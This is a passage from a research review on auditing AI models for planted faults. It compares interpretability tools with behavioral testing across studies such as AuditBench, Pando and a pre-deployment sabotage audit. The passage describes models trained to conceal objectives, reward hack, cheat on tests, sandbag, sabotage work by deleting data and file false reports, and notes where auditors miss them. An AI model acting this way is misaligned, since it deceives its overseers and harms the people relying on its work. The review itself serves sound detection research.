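Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know about the cue, because none led them to reject the faulty model. This slightly understates the effect of the highlighted pixels and the concept scores. With either one, people who hadn't heard about the cue rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations did not. But they rated the faulty model 3, the middle of the scale, so at most the explanations made them unsure.

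Only people who knew about possible cues and also had concept scores rejected the faulty model. They weren't enthusiastic about the sound model either, giving it a median rating of 3, so general suspicion may explain some of their success.

The researchers' comparison of the explanations themselves helps account for the result. On images without the cue, the scores for ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and sound models. The scores can show that a model depends on a hospital tag only if someone has put "hospital tag" on the list of concepts. Highlighted pixels also gave false alarms, often marking the tag even when the model ignored it.

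*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. Its evidence is a computed score, which can show that an explanation contains the information but not that people would notice it. Nobody appears to have repeated the user study. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested highlighted pixels with people familiar with machine learning. The highlights did not measurably help them choose between models or predict how a model would respond to a changed input, although the sample was too small to detect slight improvements.

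### Planted triggers in an image network

People have done better when they knew there was something to find. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used trojans, which are faults that researchers plant so that a specific trigger causes a specific wrong answer. For example, a carrot in a photograph made the network answer "drum" about a third of the time.

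The contest used a benchmark from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). As that paper points out, looking inside a model is worthwhile because test images can't reveal a trigger that none of them contains. Tools that generate images to excite the network don't have this limitation, and they did better on the benchmark than tools that highlight pixels in existing images.

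For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures or captions and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best tool tested before the contest, people were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. One contest entry beat that result. Multiple methods have helped people recognize triggers that are objects or patches, but triggers that change an image's whole style, such as a wood-grain texture, remain hard to recognize.

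The contestants also had to name four secret triggers without a list of options to choose from. Two of the five entries got all four right. One of these looked for concepts that affected the faulty network but not an ordinary network trained for the same task. This shortcut is clever, but an auditor of a new language model may not have a clean version to compare it with.

Everyone in the contest knew that the network had trojans, so the contest didn't test whether people would wrongly find one in a network without any. Choosing "carrot" from a list of eight options is also much easier than thinking of it unprompted.

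### Teams looking for a hidden objective

The best-known test with a language model is the auditing game of Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the designers didn't intend. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

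This is encouraging evidence that people can find a fault that a model conceals. However, the number of successful teams can't measure how much a feature dictionary helped. That would require comparing teams that differed only in whether they had one. With only four teams, a single success also changes the success rate by 25 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which access to the model's behavior alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They also note that such games are rare because they need skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer.

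### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behavior, they trained one version on example conversations and another on documents that describe the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to their planted behaviors, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

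The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each success rate is based on 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
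| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the audited model's behavior. The helper model matters a great deal because it writes many varied prompts and collects the answers. The agent alone often used the same technique poorly.

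Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer directly into likely next words, helped much on any type of model. Activation oracles and a form of steering based on confessions did somewhat better. On models trained on documents and with the weaker secrecy training, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

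All 56 models have a planted behavior, so AuditBench can't measure false alarms. Ten guesses per run is also generous. The results come from a fairly small AI agent, and a human expert might get more out of a list of features or might tire of it sooner.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sometimes a tool displays the right evidence and the auditor still fails. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint. The auditing agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

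The features did help in another case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Without an extra tool, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. When shown features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that use only behavior.

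The difference may be in how much the auditor still has to work out. "AI regulation" almost names the behavior, while "competitive programming format" names only the setting in which it occurs. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one.

Tools can also distract an auditor, as a model's weights seemed to distract people in the apartment-price experiments. Agents with summaries from the automated tester questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and many pursued irrelevant ideas from the summaries. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents wasted time investigating. Agents sometimes ignored a tool altogether. They never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

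### Predicting a model that doesn't explain itself

A tool that uses a model's internals can look useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

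The most that a tool can add has a mathematical limit. Let $D$ be the examples the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. The best achievable accuracies with and without the tool satisfy

$$\text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the answer beyond everything else the auditor has. If the model's explanation already states the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

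Language models played the auditor here too. They saw ten decisions, wrote down a rule and used it to predict the rest.

| Added information | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
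| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful. Otherwise, relevance patching, an attribution method related to gradients, was the most useful. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing, which underlie most of the displays in this report, did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues suggest an explanation. Gradient scores were high for facts that the rule used and low for the others, while scores from the sparse autoencoder features mostly did not separate the two. A feature for color, like the "capital" feature in the Dallas graph, can be active on every description of a car, whether or not the color affects the decision.

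For rules with four facts, Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the auditor identified the right facts, from 0 to 100. Relevance patching raised this score from 34 to 57, but it raised prediction accuracy only from 57 to 61 percent, because the auditor also needed the exact thresholds to predict well. A study that measured only prediction would have missed most of the tool's value to someone looking for a suspicious input.

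### Do the test models resemble real ones?

Training a fault into a model can damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their ordinary conversation quality had fallen to 86 percent of the original model's. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens then improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the poor results for internal tools may therefore come from damaged test models.

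The correction doesn't always favor internal tools, though. Wang and colleagues also trained 163 models with biases in medical questions and had an AI agent look for the bias. All three internal tools they tried, including sparse autoencoder features, helped with a racial bias. With an age bias, steering the model toward honesty lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. With a gender bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed less about the bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

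Without internal tools, the agent found the bias more often in models whose written reasoning more often gave the patient's race, sex or age as a reason, with a rank correlation of 0.79. These results are correlational, and the researchers don't claim that better conversation makes a model easier to audit.

### Clearing a sound model

Few of these studies include models with nothing planted in them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave one human auditor five versions of a Claude model. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two had not. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. The auditor then had two hours to judge the models from the agent's reports and transcripts, without seeing the models' internals.

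The auditor classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would do that one time in 32, so this is decent evidence for such a small test. The auditor found it harder to clear a model than to catch a saboteur, and was more than 97 percent sure about each of the three saboteurs but could say only that the other two models were less than 50 percent likely to be saboteurs. Those two had both shown some suspicious behavior, and one had written a plainly false report.

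The agent's overall report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost the evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report with average scores. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averages over groups of components can hide an outlier in the same way.

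These saboteurs did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues want to repeat the test with subtler sabotage and with models that detect when someone is testing them.

### What a hundred graphs cost

Birardi's figure of about two hours to analyze one attribution graph is an expert's estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Birardi's automated tool processes a typical graph in two to five minutes, plus 10 to 15 minutes to measure the features, but a person still has to check the result.

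What those five weeks can establish depends on how often the fault occurs. If the prompts are a random sample, these are the chances that at least one of the 100 triggers it:

| Share of prompts that trigger the fault | Chance of at least one in 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 3% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

If an analyst finds nothing in 100 graphs and would have recognized the fault in any of them, the fault probably affects fewer than 3 percent of such prompts. If the analyst would recognize it only half the time, the limit rises to about 6 percent. The analyst would most likely miss a fault that affects one prompt in 1,000. A sample would need about 3,000 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of including such a fault, and analyzing them would take one person roughly three years. If the fault depends on a secret phrase that never occurs in the prompts being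 sampled, no random sample will include it.

Reading transcripts of a model's behavior is faster. If each takes five minutes, the same 200 hours cover 2,400 transcripts, and finding no sign of the fault in them would limit it to about 0.12 percent of prompts. To be worth the time, an attribution graph therefore has to reveal more, on average, than 24 transcripts would. That is plausible for a prompt that an auditor already finds suspicious, but not for one picked at random.

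### Two readings of the evidence

People who favor examining a model's internals can argue that behavioral tests reveal only the behavior an auditor manages to elicit. A model might conceal its objective, explain itself falsely or behave well because it recognizes a test. Internal evidence helped in some such cases. Relevance patching improved predictions when models gave false explanations, and agents used sparse autoencoder features to find the bias against AI regulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' written explanations of activations also helped agents.

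Simpler methods usually found the same faults with less effort. The best tools in AuditBench examined only the model's behavior, and so did the human auditor who caught the saboteurs. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. Behavioral methods are also available to more auditors, since people outside the company generally can't see a model's activations before release, as *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes.

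Simpler methods currently have better evidence behind them than lists of features and attribution graphs do, but the tests favor the simpler methods in one important way. Researchers confirm that they have planted a fault by making the model show it, so suitable prompts can bring out every fault in AuditBench. Such a benchmark almost by definition leaves out faults that no practical set of prompts would provoke, which are the ones where views of the model's internals would matter most.

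A fairer test would use triggers that auditors are very unlikely to guess and include some models with nothing wrong with them. Human auditors would get the same number of hours with either internal views or a good set of behavioral tools. Image trojans come closest to having such triggers. With these trojans, generated pictures helped people recognize triggers that ordinary test images would not have revealed.
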